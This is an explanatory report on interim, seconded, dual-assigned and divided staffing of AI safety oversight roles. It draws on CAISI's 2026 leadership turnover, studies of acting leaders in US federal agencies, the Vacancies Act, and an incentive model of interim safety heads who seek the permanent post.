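# Interim and shared staffing of AI safety oversight roles

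## What an AI safety oversight role is and the ways it can be staffed

The company that builds a new AI model is the first to decide whether it is safe enough to train further or release. Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they must do in response to the results. Safety staff typically test a model during training and again before release for abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They compare the results with a threshold the framework set in advance. If the model crosses it, the framework calls for safeguards, which may include tighter security around the model's files, filters that refuse certain requests, or a delay until such protections exist. A senior person or a committee then signs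 off, and the chief executive or the board usually makes the final decision.

Governments have also set up institutes that run their own tests, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is a small unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement-science agency. It tests companies' models for threats that include offensive hacking and help with building biological or nuclear weapons (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Companies give CAISI access by agreement, and Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates the use or development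 of AI (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

In companies and institutes, a small number of people are responsible for checking AI models. Often they are filling in until a successor arrives, on loan from another organisation, or doing the work alongside another job. These arrangements might affect how hard they press their concerns after a bad test result. The arrangements might also bring in expertise, or keep the work going when a permanent appointment would take months.

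### Four powers

An oversight role is a post whose holder can examine an AI system or its developer and has at least one power to act on safety grounds. Examining requires access to information such as test results, incident logs and the model itself. The holder may also be able to require further tests or safeguards, delay or block a training run or release, or report above their own manager to a board, a minister, a legislature or the public. Few posts combine access with all three of these powers. An adviser who sees test results but can only offer an opinion to the manager who asked for it does not hold an oversight role.

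Different people can hold these powers over the same model, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a frontier developer, to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models on national security grounds, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, or about two weeks, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Anthropic said at the time that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, though this is the company's account, not CAISI's. CAISI's staff tested the safeguards, while the department above them held the power to block access.

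CAISI has no such power of its own. NIST's *Our Leadership Team* describes the parent institute as a "non-regulatory agency", and NIST (2025) presents CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, which describes a service rather than an inspectorate. CAISI also has incomplete information about the field. NDTV noted that the participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI when the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies.

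CAISI kept the power to report, but that has shrunk too. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, after press reports that the administration had directed it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. An executive order of 2 June had directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capability of advanced models, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The Associated Press reported that by November CAISI had stopped publishing. Its director therefore sees what companies agree to show and can pass findings up through the government, which only just meets the definition of an oversight role.

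### Control and accountability

Control is the power to change what the organisation does, including stopping a release. Accountability is an identifiable person's duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. A person can have one without the other. Suppose a developer's head of safety signs the report on a model's test results and the board will question her if the report proves wrong, but the chief executive can release the model whatever she writes. She is accountable for the report but has no control over the release. An engineer on night duty who can halt a training run, and whose decisions nobody reviews, has control without accountability.

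The dispute over CAISI's publications has the same structure. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. If the instruction to stop came from outside CAISI, as the press reports in Budd's letter suggest, anyone who answers for CAISI has to explain a decision someone else made.

Independence means freedom from rewards, penalties or duties that favour one answer to the safety question. A veto over releases would give the head of safety in the example control, but she would still lack independence if her bonus depended on the release date.

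### Acting, seconded, dual-assigned and divided

An acting or interim holder exercises a post's powers until a permanent holder takes over. The appointment is expected to end, even if nobody knows when. ExecutiveGov's *Zeke Maldonado Named Commerce Principal Deputy CIO* describes a standard example from outside AI safety. Maldonado became acting chief information officer at FEMA, the US emergency management agency, in February 2026. The agency chose a permanent one in August, and he went back to being the deputy. In AI safety, OpenAI has had an interim head of safety systems, and the UK institute has had an interim director.

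Someone who holds a role for a short term is not necessarily an acting holder. David Sacks, the White House's first "AI and crypto czar", was a special government employee limited to 130 days of service, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). The limit came with his employment status, and he was not filling in for anyone else.

A secondee works temporarily for a host organisation while keeping a job, or a right to return, at a home employer. This continuing tie separates a secondee from someone who has changed jobs. A former employee may keep friends, shares or habits of mind from the old company, and critics may have good reason to ask about them, but the old company no longer decides that person's promotions.

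A dual-assigned holder has an oversight role and another post at the same time, and neither has to be temporary. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a US regulator, named Beth Puchek chief AI officer while she remained its chief data officer, according to MeriTalk's *CPSC Names Beth Puchek Chief AI Officer*. Her new duties cover both deploying AI inside the agency and governing it. Among frontier developers, the best-known post that raises the question of dual assignment is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company applies its safety framework.

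A divided role is an oversight role whose duties are split among several people or teams, or rotate between them. One team may test for cyber risks and another for biological risks, while a committee decides on release. In a rotation, the authority to halt a training run may pass to a different person or team each week.

These terms describe different aspects of how a post is staffed. "Acting" refers to how long the holder expects to stay, "seconded" to who else employs them, "dual-assigned" to what other work they do, and "divided" to how many people share the work. Several terms can apply to the same person, and evidence about the effects of one arrangement should not be treated as evidence about another.

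Four other situations look similar but are distinct. A vacancy is any period with no permanent holder, so a post can be vacant while someone acts in it. An empty post is a vacancy in which nobody acts, so its powers lapse or pass informally to whoever takes them up. Turnover is the rate at which holders leave. A post can lose three permanent holders in two years, each of whom meant to stay, without ever having an acting holder. In ordinary deputising, a deputy covers an absence while the holder keeps the post and answers for it on returning.

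Outsourcing means buying the work from an outside firm. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent firms that evaluate their companies' safety practices, but the Associated Press observed that the companies can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations. The client therefore keeps the power to decide. A contract could give the outside firm something closer to an oversight role, for instance by letting it publish without the client's permission.

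These arrangements differ largely in who controls the role holder's pay and career prospects. The table shows the usual pattern, but a particular statute or contract may differ.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who appraises | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting holder | Whoever fills the permanent post, or a standing rule of succession | The organisation, often at the rate for the person's regular post | The superior, who may also choose the permanent holder | When the permanent holder starts, or a legal time limit runs out |
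| Secondee | Host and home employer, by agreement | Home employer, host, or both | The host for daily work, the home employer for promotion | On the agreed date, with a return home |
| Dual-assigned holder | The appointing authority for each post | Usually the budget of the main post | A superior for each post, or one for both | When the holder gives up either post |
| Divided role | Whoever allots the duties | Each member's own unit | Each member's own manager, with perhaps nobody judging the whole | No set date; members rotate or the organisation redraws the duties |
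| Deputy covering an absence | The holder, or a standing rule | The deputy's ordinary employer | The holder | When the holder returns |
| Outside contractor | The organisation that buys the service | The same organisation, through a fee | The buyer, by renewing the contract or not | When the contract ends |

### The CAISI succession of 2026

CAISI had three leaders in 2026, and their cases test most of these definitions. The centre began under President Biden in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Most accounts of the succession call the centre CAISI.

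Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was the first. On 23 April the Commerce Department confirmed that it had selected Chris Fall instead, thanked Burns for his willingness to serve, and said that it had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Accounts differ on whether Burns had properly started. Mitchell's sources said he was still being onboarded when the department changed its mind. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), said he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The reported reason also comes from anonymous sources. According to the Post's account, relayed in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, the White House had realised that Burns used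 to work for Anthropic, a company with which the administration was in a legal fight.

Burns was neither acting nor seconded. The Commerce Department had picked him as director, and the reports describe him as having left Anthropic, with no mention of a job to return to. His case therefore belongs under turnover. The reported objection to him resembles the usual worry that secondees are loyal to another employer, and it shows that officials may act on that worry even after the formal tie has ended.

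Fall is harder to classify. The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July, in a statement for Axios' *Scoop*, that he was resigning after three months, and Johnson obtained no further details. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, put this slightly more strongly, writing that the arrangement had been "understood from the outset" as interim, which implies that the intention was shared. In April, however, the department's spokesman had called Fall the "next Director" and credited him with the scientific leadership that the job required, without mentioning a limited term.

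Both statements can be true if the department told Fall, but not the public, that his appointment was temporary. He would then have been an acting director with a permanent director's title, and the companies whose models he tested would have had no way of knowing. If instead the official was trying to make an awkward departure look better, Fall was a permanent director who left early. The distinction matters because a short horizon can change a person's conduct only if they know about it. An unnamed official's statement after the event is weak support for treating Fall's three months as evidence of how interim leaders behave.

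Arvind Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, became director of NIST on 30 June. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department announced that he would "continue to oversee CAISI" and would also serve as its acting director. His role is acting because the department said it was looking for a permanent director, and dual-assigned because he still runs NIST. Since CAISI sits within NIST, he is also his own supervisor, which removes a layer of review for concerns that CAISI's director would once have taken to the head of NIST. However, the head of a whole institute probably has more influence with the Commerce Secretary than the head of one small unit.

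NIST also uses this arrangement outside AI safety. The Commerce Department's *Craig Burkhardt* describes how NIST's deputy director also served as acting director until a permanent director could be sworn in. NIST's staff announcements of June 2025 show acting heads in its communications laboratory, finance office, legal office and standards coordination office, among others. NIST commonly covers a vacancy by giving one person two posts, so Raman's two posts are weak evidence that anyone meant to downgrade the testing of AI models.

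In July the department expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks", and Raman was already reviewing candidates. But on 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader and that Raman, the head of its parent institute, was also serving as its acting director. By then he had held the role for almost sixteen weeks, longer than Fall's whole tenure.

How much he controls is less certain. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story published by CNA on 12 October and citing the news site The Information, reported that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. Three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House and report to them. Two former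 government officials later told the Associated Press that a White House office had informally asked CAISI staff to report to it. Critics feared that this change would put political pressure on the findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and money.

All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. If the account is right, the post is also divided, because Raman holds the title and is accountable for the centre while others direct at least part of its work. Judging by the dates, the co-management would have begun in about April, so Fall would have shared the job for most or all of his time in it. Budd's June letter supports the account slightly, since he addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Lutnick, but the first two had wide duties in AI policy and were natural people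 to write to anyway.

Cairncross lost his own post in November, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported. Jay Clayton will serve as acting national cyber director until the Senate confirms the president's nominee, Kirsten Davies, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton is also director of national intelligence and chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. If the co-manager role comes with the cyber director's office, CAISI now answers to a second official who is both acting and holding another post.

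## Acting leaders, short time horizons and agency performance

Most of the evidence on acting leaders comes from US federal agencies, where they are common. More than 1,100 senior federal posts require nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. In the periods studied, those posts lacked a confirmed holder about a fifth of the time, according to O'Connell (2025). Acting secretaries headed cabinet departments on about 10 per cent of days in the first Trump administration and over 7 per cent in the Biden administration, compared with under 3 per cent under each of the two presidents before Trump. Studies of these vacancies measure how well agencies perform in general, not whether acting leaders are less willing to stop something dangerous, so they bear on only part of what an oversight role involves.

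### The argument from short time horizons

In January 2021 Kathleen McGettigan, a career executive, became acting director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which administers the federal workforce. The agency had a long-standing backlog of retirement claims, which staff processed by hand in an abandoned limestone mine 230 feet below Boyers, Pennsylvania. Automating the work would have taken a complicated procurement and the cooperation of hundreds of other agencies. McGettigan knew that she would serve only until the Senate confirmed someone else, which it did that June. Richardson, Piper and Lewis, in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (2025), use her case to explain why an acting leader would leave such a problem alone. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

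1. An acting leader expects to leave soon.
2. A leader who expects to leave soon avoids projects that she cannot finish.
3. Staff and outside supporters also expect her to leave, so they put little effort into anything new that she starts.
4. Some of an agency's most important work takes years and needs the leader, the staff and outsiders to commit to it.
5. That work therefore stalls while the leader is acting.

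US courts have usually held that an acting leader authorised by statute has the same authority as the permanent officer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026). In the terms used for oversight roles, she has as much control as a permanent holder. Any weakness comes from what she and the people around her expect to happen next, rather than from limits on her legal powers.

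Acting leaders have good reason to expect a short stay. Piper and Lewis (2022), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, examined the heads of federal agencies from January 2017 to June 2020. Acting heads served 10 to 11 months on average, compared with 21 to 22 months for confirmed heads. The most common tenure for an acting head was about three months.

Staff also have reasons to put less effort into an acting leader's plans. OPM's career officials could expect the next director to drop a reform of retirement claims in favour of data security, or to hire more clerks instead of buying software. An acting leader also cannot credibly promise to reward hard work or punish delay, since she may leave before she can do either. Members of Congress are slow to fund a plan whose sponsor is about to leave, and other agencies are slow to change their procedures for it.

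In an oversight role, the argument applies to some duties much more than others. An acting holder with the power to delay a release can use it in her first week, with immediate effect. Developing a reliable test for a danger that nobody has yet measured is more like clearing the retirement backlog, and if the argument is right, she will probably leave it to her successor.

Several objections concern who becomes an acting leader. Many are career officials who know the agency better than the political appointee they replace. Piper and Lewis cite earlier research in which programmes run by career managers outperformed comparable ones run by appointees, but those managers held their jobs permanently. An acting career official has the expertise but also a short time horizon, so she might do better than a poor appointee but worse than she would if she held the job permanently.

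Other acting leaders are political allies chosen by the president. Richardson and colleagues accept that White House backing may let such a person achieve more, because outsiders take her requests seriously. But in an oversight role, an acting leader who owes her position to the president's confidence, and can lose it at any moment, is less independent when a safety finding is unwelcome to him.

The argument is hardest to apply to acting leaders who stay for years. If several nominations have failed and no replacement is in sight, an acting leader may begin to plan like a permanent one, and staff and outsiders may start to treat her as one. Piper and Lewis are more doubtful. They describe Loren Sweatt, who was acting head of the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, for 11 quarters. Throughout that time President Trump kept nominating Scott Mugno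 for the job, so Sweatt could have lost it at short notice. By this account, how long a leader expects to stay matters more than how long she actually stays. An organisation could therefore lengthen an acting leader's time horizon by guaranteeing her a minimum term, without making her permanent.

### The Vacancies Act

These expectations come partly from US law. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, usually called the Vacancies Act, governs who may temporarily fill an executive-branch post that needs Senate confirmation. By default, the "first assistant" to the post, typically the deputy, takes over. The president may instead choose an official whom the Senate has confirmed for another post, in the same agency or elsewhere, or an employee of the agency who worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy and is paid at or above GS-15, the top grade of the general civil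 service scale.

An acting official may serve for 210 days from the date of the vacancy if the president nominates nobody. The limit is 300 days at the start of a new administration, according to *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. If the president does nominate someone, an acting official may serve while the Senate considers the nomination. If the Senate rejects or returns the nomination, or the president withdraws it, another 210 days begin. The same rules apply to a second nomination, but a third brings no extra time.

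These periods can add up to a long tenure. Suppose the president nominates someone on the last permitted day and the Senate returns the nomination after 180 days. The president waits another 210 days and nominates someone else, and the Senate returns that nomination after 180 days too. The acting official can then serve a final 210 days, for a total of 210 + 180 + 210 + 180 + 210 = 990 days, or about two years and eight months. She could never count on more than seven months during that time, since a confirmation could end her service during either nomination.

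An official who acts outside these rules risks having her decisions undone. Some statutes and regulations reserve duties exclusively for the holder of a post. When nobody is lawfully acting in that post, only the head of the agency may carry out those duties. If anyone else does, the action has no legal force and the agency cannot approve it afterwards. Enforcement depends mostly on lawsuits by people the action has harmed. The GAO also reports breaches to Congress. GAO's *Department of Defense, Office of Inspector General* (2022), for instance, found that an acting inspector general had served longer than the law allowed.

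Agencies can often avoid the time limits by leaving the post formally vacant and delegating its duties to a lower official, who "performs the duties" of the post under an internal order. They can delegate any duty that is not exclusive to the post, and by O'Connell's account most duties are not. The official has a different title from an acting leader but nearly the same power, and such orders generally have no time limit.

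Federal appeals courts disagree about how much of a vacant post's work an agency can delegate. In *Arthrex v. Smith & Nephew* (2022), the Federal Circuit read the Federal Vacancies Reform Act as covering only duties that an agency cannot delegate. Under that reading, an agency may delegate most or even all of the post's work. The Third Circuit was stricter in *United States v. Giraud* (2025), holding that an agency may not use a general power of delegation to transfer all of a post's functions in a way that amounts to acting service. Brannon and Wilhelm (2025), in *The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998*, therefore say only that service under a lawful delegation "might not" be subject to the Act's limits.

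Many AI oversight roles fall outside the Act. The Commerce Department chooses CAISI's director itself, so the 210-day limit does not apply to an acting director there. AI companies are private employers and may keep an interim head of safety for as long as they like, unless their own rules prevent it. The national cyber director, however, needs Senate confirmation, so the Act covers Jay Clayton's acting service in that post.

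### How insiders rated their own agencies

The best evidence on whether acting leadership does harm comes from a survey of federal executives that academics and the non-profit Partnership for Public Service ran in 2020. They invited 16,232 political appointees and senior career managers, and 1,485 (9.1 per cent) completed it. Piper and Lewis used executives' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how effectively their own agency carried out its mission. They averaged these ratings for each of 77 agencies that had at least five respondents and a head who required Senate confirmation. They also counted the months each agency had spent without a confirmed head between Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and the start of the survey in June 2020. The average was 17 months out of a possible 42.

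Agencies with longer vacancies had lower ratings. Piper and Lewis's headline finding is that agencies with a vacancy of three to four years were rated about one standard deviation lower than agencies with consistent confirmed leadership. (The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the agencies' scores vary, was 0.49 points.) This is the top of their range, as their models estimate a rating 0.25 to 0.46 points lower for a post vacant for all 42 months, or about half to nearly one standard deviation. The lowest estimate comes from the model with no control variables, where the relationship could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.11). The relationship is clearer in the models that control for the agencies' structure, priority and earlier quality.

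The survey also let Piper and Lewis test the steps of the time-horizon argument separately, which makes the study more useful than the overall figure alone. They asked executives whether their agency was "investing now to enable our future success". Agreement fell by about 0.11 points, on a scale from 0 to 4, for every 12 months of vacancy. The argument depends most on this result, but the paper somewhat overstates it. It describes a vacancy of two to three years as lowering agreement by about a standard deviation, but its own estimate implies a drop of 0.22 to 0.33 points, and the standard deviation is 0.58.

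Executives in agencies with long vacancies also said that political appointees and congressional committees made less effort to get the agency what it needed. For appointees, the drop was about 0.20 points a year, the largest in the study. The estimate for the White House was also negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The study's evidence that vacancies lead staff to withhold effort is weaker than its evidence that they reduce long-term planning and political support. Executives were less satisfied with their agency when vacancies were long, but they were not clearly less likely to say that it had a sense of urgency. The survey took place in the first months of the pandemic, when most agencies had obvious reasons for urgency, so reduced effort may have been hard to detect.

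Even the finding on satisfaction conflicts with other evidence. Amanda Rutherford and Taha Hameduddin (2022), in *Vacancies among appointees in U.S. federal agencies*, combined records of vacancies in 42 agencies with six rounds of government staff surveys. Upper-level employees were at times slightly more satisfied when their agency had an executive vacancy, as O'Connell reports. Weaker evidence suggested that they were also less likely to plan to leave for another job after a vacancy at the head of the agency. Grossmann (2024), in *How Bureaucrats deal with political chaos above*, took this to suggest that chaos at the top may not degrade the whole agency.

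The two results may be compatible. A vacancy at the top gives senior career officials more responsibility, and many will enjoy that even if the agency's longer projects have stopped. Their satisfaction would matter in a small testing institute, where losing a few specialists could do more damage than a delayed plan. But the gain in satisfaction was marginal and appeared only some of the time, so it is weak evidence that an acting head would improve retention.

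### How outsiders rated them, and how the effect changes over time

Executives who rate their own agency may want to flatter it. Richardson and colleagues therefore used a different part of the same survey, in which executives rated agencies other than their own. Each respondent named the three agencies they worked with most, and later rated those three and two others. This produced 4,555 ratings from almost 1,400 people. A statistical model adjusted for some people rating more harshly than others, and gave more weight to those who worked closely with the agency. The scores ran from −1.96 to 1.41, with a standard deviation of 0.78.

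In the main analysis, Richardson and colleagues compared the scores of 125 agencies with the number of months that each agency's nearest Senate-confirmed post had been vacant. They controlled for the agency's ideological reputation, the skill of its workforce under President Obama, its place in the government's structure, and whether its department dealt with one of Trump's campaign priorities. Every 12 months of vacancy was associated with a score 0.14 to 0.17 lower. The larger figure applies to the 101 agencies that a Senate-confirmed appointee is supposed to head directly. A vacancy lasting the whole 42 months was associated with a score about 0.50 lower, or two-thirds of a standard deviation.

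Those figures assume that each extra month does the same harm. Richardson and colleagues also fitted a curve, which lets the harm change as the vacancy goes on. For all 125 agencies, the published coefficients give the following formula, where *m* is the number of months vacant:

change in score = −0.029*m* + 0.0004*m*²

The first term lowers the score by 0.029 for each month. The second raises it in proportion to the square of *m*, so its effect is tiny at first but grows quickly. After 12 months the terms are −0.348 and +0.058, so the score is about 0.29 lower. After 24 months they are −0.696 and +0.230, so it is about 0.47 lower. The score therefore falls by 0.29 in the first year but only 0.18 in the second. Under the formula, it reaches its lowest point at *m* = 0.029 ÷ (2 × 0.0004), or about 36 months, and then rises.

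The table compares this curve with the straight-line estimate and with the curve for agencies that an appointee heads directly, whose coefficients are −0.037 and +0.0005. All values are calculated from the paper's rounded coefficients.

| Months vacant | Straight line, all agencies | Curve, all agencies | Curve, appointee-headed agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| 12 | −0.14 | −0.29 | −0.37 |
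| 24 | −0.29 | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| 36 | −0.43 | −0.53 | −0.68 |
| 42 | −0.50 | −0.51 | −0.67 |

The straight line and the curve give almost the same estimate for a vacancy of three and a half years, but their estimates for a vacancy of six months or a year differ by a factor of two. The choice between them matters a good deal for interim posts in AI safety, which have tended to last for months. If the curve is right, most of the damage comes early, and an organisation gains more by shortening an ordinary vacancy than by ending one that has already lasted for years.

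The evidence for the upturn at the end is much weaker. Any curve with a negative linear term and a positive squared term must turn upward somewhere, whether or not agencies recover. Rounding alone leaves the turning point anywhere between about 32 and 42 months, and the data stop at 42. For the full set of agencies, the squared term is statistically significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. Piper and Lewis, using the insiders' ratings, found no evidence that the relationship bends. Richardson and colleagues themselves call the possible recovery "suggestive".

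They explain the flattening by adaptation, in which the acting leader takes a longer view after a long enough vacancy and everyone else adjusts. The Vacancies Act offers some support for this. If a post was vacant on inauguration day in 2017 and had no nominee, nobody could act in it under the Act after 16 November of that year. Unless the agency had its own succession law, whoever ran it from then on probably did so under a delegation with no end date. The longest vacancies may therefore include many in which the person in charge no longer had a deadline, and the time-horizon argument implies less harm in those cases.

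The flattening could also reflect which posts stay vacant. The posts that presidents leave vacant for a whole term may be the ones whose agencies can best manage without a confirmed head. If so, the flattening would be weak evidence of how any single agency changes over time. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two explanations, because it does not measure the same agency at both 12 and 36 months.

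### Vacancy and turnover

Both studies also counted the leaders in each post, because frequent departures might cause the harm that researchers attribute to vacancies. Turnover and vacancy can move in opposite directions. The Department of Veterans Affairs had four secretaries, acting or confirmed, during Trump's first term, but the post was vacant for only about four of its 48 months. OSHA had one leader, but its top post was vacant for the whole term.

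Outsiders rated agencies with more leaders higher, by 0.09 to 0.12 points for each additional leader when the length of the vacancy was the same. Piper and Lewis found no clear effect in either direction among insiders. They suggest that the outsiders' ratings may be higher because a series of confirmed leaders shows that the president and the Senate care enough about an agency to keep filling the post.

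Turnover may harm an agency's performance. O'Connell describes research on US attorneys, the federal government's regional chief prosecutors, in which higher turnover led to lower output, measured by total prison sentences per prosecutor. CAISI has had both turnover and long vacancies, and their effects need separate evidence because the estimates for long vacancies are a poor guide to the effect of its departures.

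### Do vacancies cause poor performance?

A troubled agency may be harder to staff, since good candidates avoid it and senators use its nominees to air their complaints. Poor performance would then cause long vacancies. Piper and Lewis checked whether agencies with less skilled workforces under Obama had longer vacancies under Trump. They found no statistically clear relationship, although the estimate pointed in that direction. They also repeated their main analysis using only highly skilled agencies and presidential priorities, where this problem should be smaller, and got similar results.

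A third factor might also cause both long vacancies and poor performance. For example, a president who dislikes an agency may neglect its nominations and cut its budget. Piper and Lewis ran separate analyses for agencies whose ideological reputation was opposed to the president's and for those that handled his priorities, and found that vacancies were associated with lower ratings in both groups. They also calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would need to be to overturn the result. It would have to explain more than a quarter of the remaining variation in both performance and vacancy length to remove the effect completely. About 5 per cent would be enough to make the effect statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is a low threshold given how complicated the health of a government agency is.

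The ratings are another weak point because they are opinions. An executive who knows that an agency has gone two years without a confirmed head may rate it lower for that reason alone. Partisanship seems to be a smaller problem, since Republican and Democratic executives broadly agreed on which agencies did well. When Richardson and colleagues dropped the agencies on which the parties clearly disagreed, the link between vacancies and ratings became slightly stronger. But their study does not independently confirm Piper and Lewis's, because both use the same survey and cover the same administration and largely the same vacancies.

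Other kinds of evidence point the same way but don't settle the matter. O'Connell cites a review of 41 government failures between 2001 and 2014, in which vacancies and delayed appointments contributed to eight. She also cites work linking delays in confirming leaders at FEMA to slow progress on the national plan for catastrophic hurricanes before Hurricane Katrina. Planning for a rare disaster is the sort of work that should suffer if the time-horizon argument is right. However, in an interview study of former acting leaders from a range of agencies, most said they had not hesitated in carrying out their duties. People are not the best judges of their own hesitancy, and although these leaders may well be right about the decisions that reached them, the time-horizon argument is mainly about projects that nobody started.

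Richardson and colleagues note that an acting official usually runs a "vacant" post, so the studies mostly compare one kind of leader with another and offer little evidence about having no leader at all. Even this may be too simple. O'Connell reports a count of 301 cabinet-department posts on a single day in April 2019, in which confirmed officials held 64 per cent, acting officials held 13 per cent, and 23 per cent had neither, presumably because someone lower down was doing the work under a delegation. Acting officials are probably more common at the head of an agency than in the lower posts that make up most of this count. Still, an estimate for "vacancy" combines people who have a deadline with people who do not.

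The effects of an acting official's short time horizon are hard to separate from those of overwork. Many acting officials have several jobs at once, which divides their attention, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Updating the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*. If an agency does badly under a deputy who is also still doing her old job, the cause may be her workload rather than her short horizon. A guaranteed term would lengthen her horizon, but she would still need relief from the other job to reduce her workload.

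The evidence makes it likely that long vacancies do some harm to federal agencies, partly through lost planning and political support. The size and shape of the effect are uncertain. The studies also do not show that Senate-confirmed appointees make the best leaders. Piper and Lewis say explicitly that a permanent career official might do better than either an appointee or an acting leader. This comparison is the relevant one for most AI oversight roles, which never involve the Senate.

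### Why presidents leave posts vacant

Some presidents prefer not to fill vacancies quickly, even if the vacancies harm agencies. In 2019, Trump told reporters, "I sort of like 'acting'. It gives me more flexibility."

Christina Kinane's *Control without Confirmation* (2021) treats this as a strategy that any president might use. In her model, as O'Connell describes it, presidents fill minor posts with interim appointees at once. In important posts, they are more likely to install an interim appointee if they want the agency to do more, and more likely to leave the post empty if they want it to do less. Kinane found both patterns for important posts in records of cabinet departments from 1977 to 2016, though O'Connell notes that the pattern for empty posts held only before the 1998 Act.

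However, a later study that she summarizes, covering 402 posts in the first year of three administrations, found that presidents were more likely to choose their own acting official over the default deputy in agencies that were ideologically opposed to them or tied to their campaign promises. They were less likely to leave posts in opposed agencies vacant or filled by career staff. So a president hostile to an agency may prefer a trusted acting official to a vacancy.

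An acting official whom the president sends in to expand an agency may behave quite differently from one sent in to restrain it, or from a deputy who inherits the job by default, even though all three expect to leave. These possible differences weaken any general estimate of what acting leaders do. For an oversight role, it is worth finding out who chose the acting holder and for what purpose before drawing conclusions from the title.

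Voters do little to discourage presidents from relying on acting officials. Piper and David Miller's 2024 article, *Acting(s) without Consequence*, refers in its subtitle to the "(lack of) public costs" of vacancies and acting officials. O'Connell describes three experiments that tested whether public opinion might deter the practice. Respondents punished the White House only when particular scandals were involved, and an acting leader who quietly postpones a difficult project for a year is unlikely to cause a scandal. O'Connell also finds that presidents seldom face much other outside pressure to send the Senate a nominee.

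## Acting watchdogs who want the permanent post

An acting overseer who hopes to keep the job may lose it over an unwelcome finding if the people she oversees also choose the permanent holder. This risk can affect even her quick decisions, whereas a short time horizon mainly threatens work that takes years.

Suppose a developer's interim head of safety wants the permanent job and has a 60 per cent chance of getting it. The executives who will decide are keen to release a new model, and she thinks blocking it would cut her chance to 40 per cent. The job is worth $2 million to her, counting salary, shares and later prospects. Her expected gain is 0.6 × $2 million = $1.2 million if she approves the release, and 0.4 × $2 million = $800,000 if she blocks it. Blocking therefore costs her $400,000 in expectation, even though nobody has threatened her or offered her anything.

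Someone identical except that she is about to retire might decide differently in the same post. Suppose that either woman would pay $1 million to avoid having approved a dangerous model, and $100,000 to avoid the arguments and extra work that follow a block. The retiree will block the release if she thinks the chance of danger is above 10 per cent, because 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000. Blocking would also cost the candidate $400,000 in job prospects, so she will block only if she thinks the chance is above 50 per cent. If both put the risk at 30 per cent, the retiree blocks the model and the candidate approves it. Both would stop a model that they were sure was dangerous, so the incentive matters most when test results are ambiguous.

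The calculation depends on what the executives want. If they prefer a strict head of safety, blocking a release might raise the candidate's chance of getting the post to 70 per cent and be worth $200,000 to her. She might then hold back a harmless model to look tough, which would also be a loss of independence.

Her incentive also changes with her chance of getting the job. If each block reduces that chance by a third, the first costs her $400,000, the second about $267,000 and the third about $178,000. The favourite for the job therefore has the most to lose by blocking, and a candidate who no longer expects to get it has almost as little to lose as the retiree.

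Permanent holders also have something to lose, since their superiors can usually dismiss them. But dismissing a permanent holder is a visible step that a superior may have to explain, while removing an acting one only requires appointing somebody else.

### Who appoints an inspector general

US inspectors general are the best-studied overseers in this position. Each one audits and investigates a federal agency from within. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them access to the agency's records, the power to subpoena documents and the right to hire their own staff. They recommend changes to the agency, and its head must pass their twice-yearly reports to Congress unaltered. Because their power lies in examining and reporting, an inspector who goes easy on an agency would mainly choose less sensitive subjects or write milder reports.

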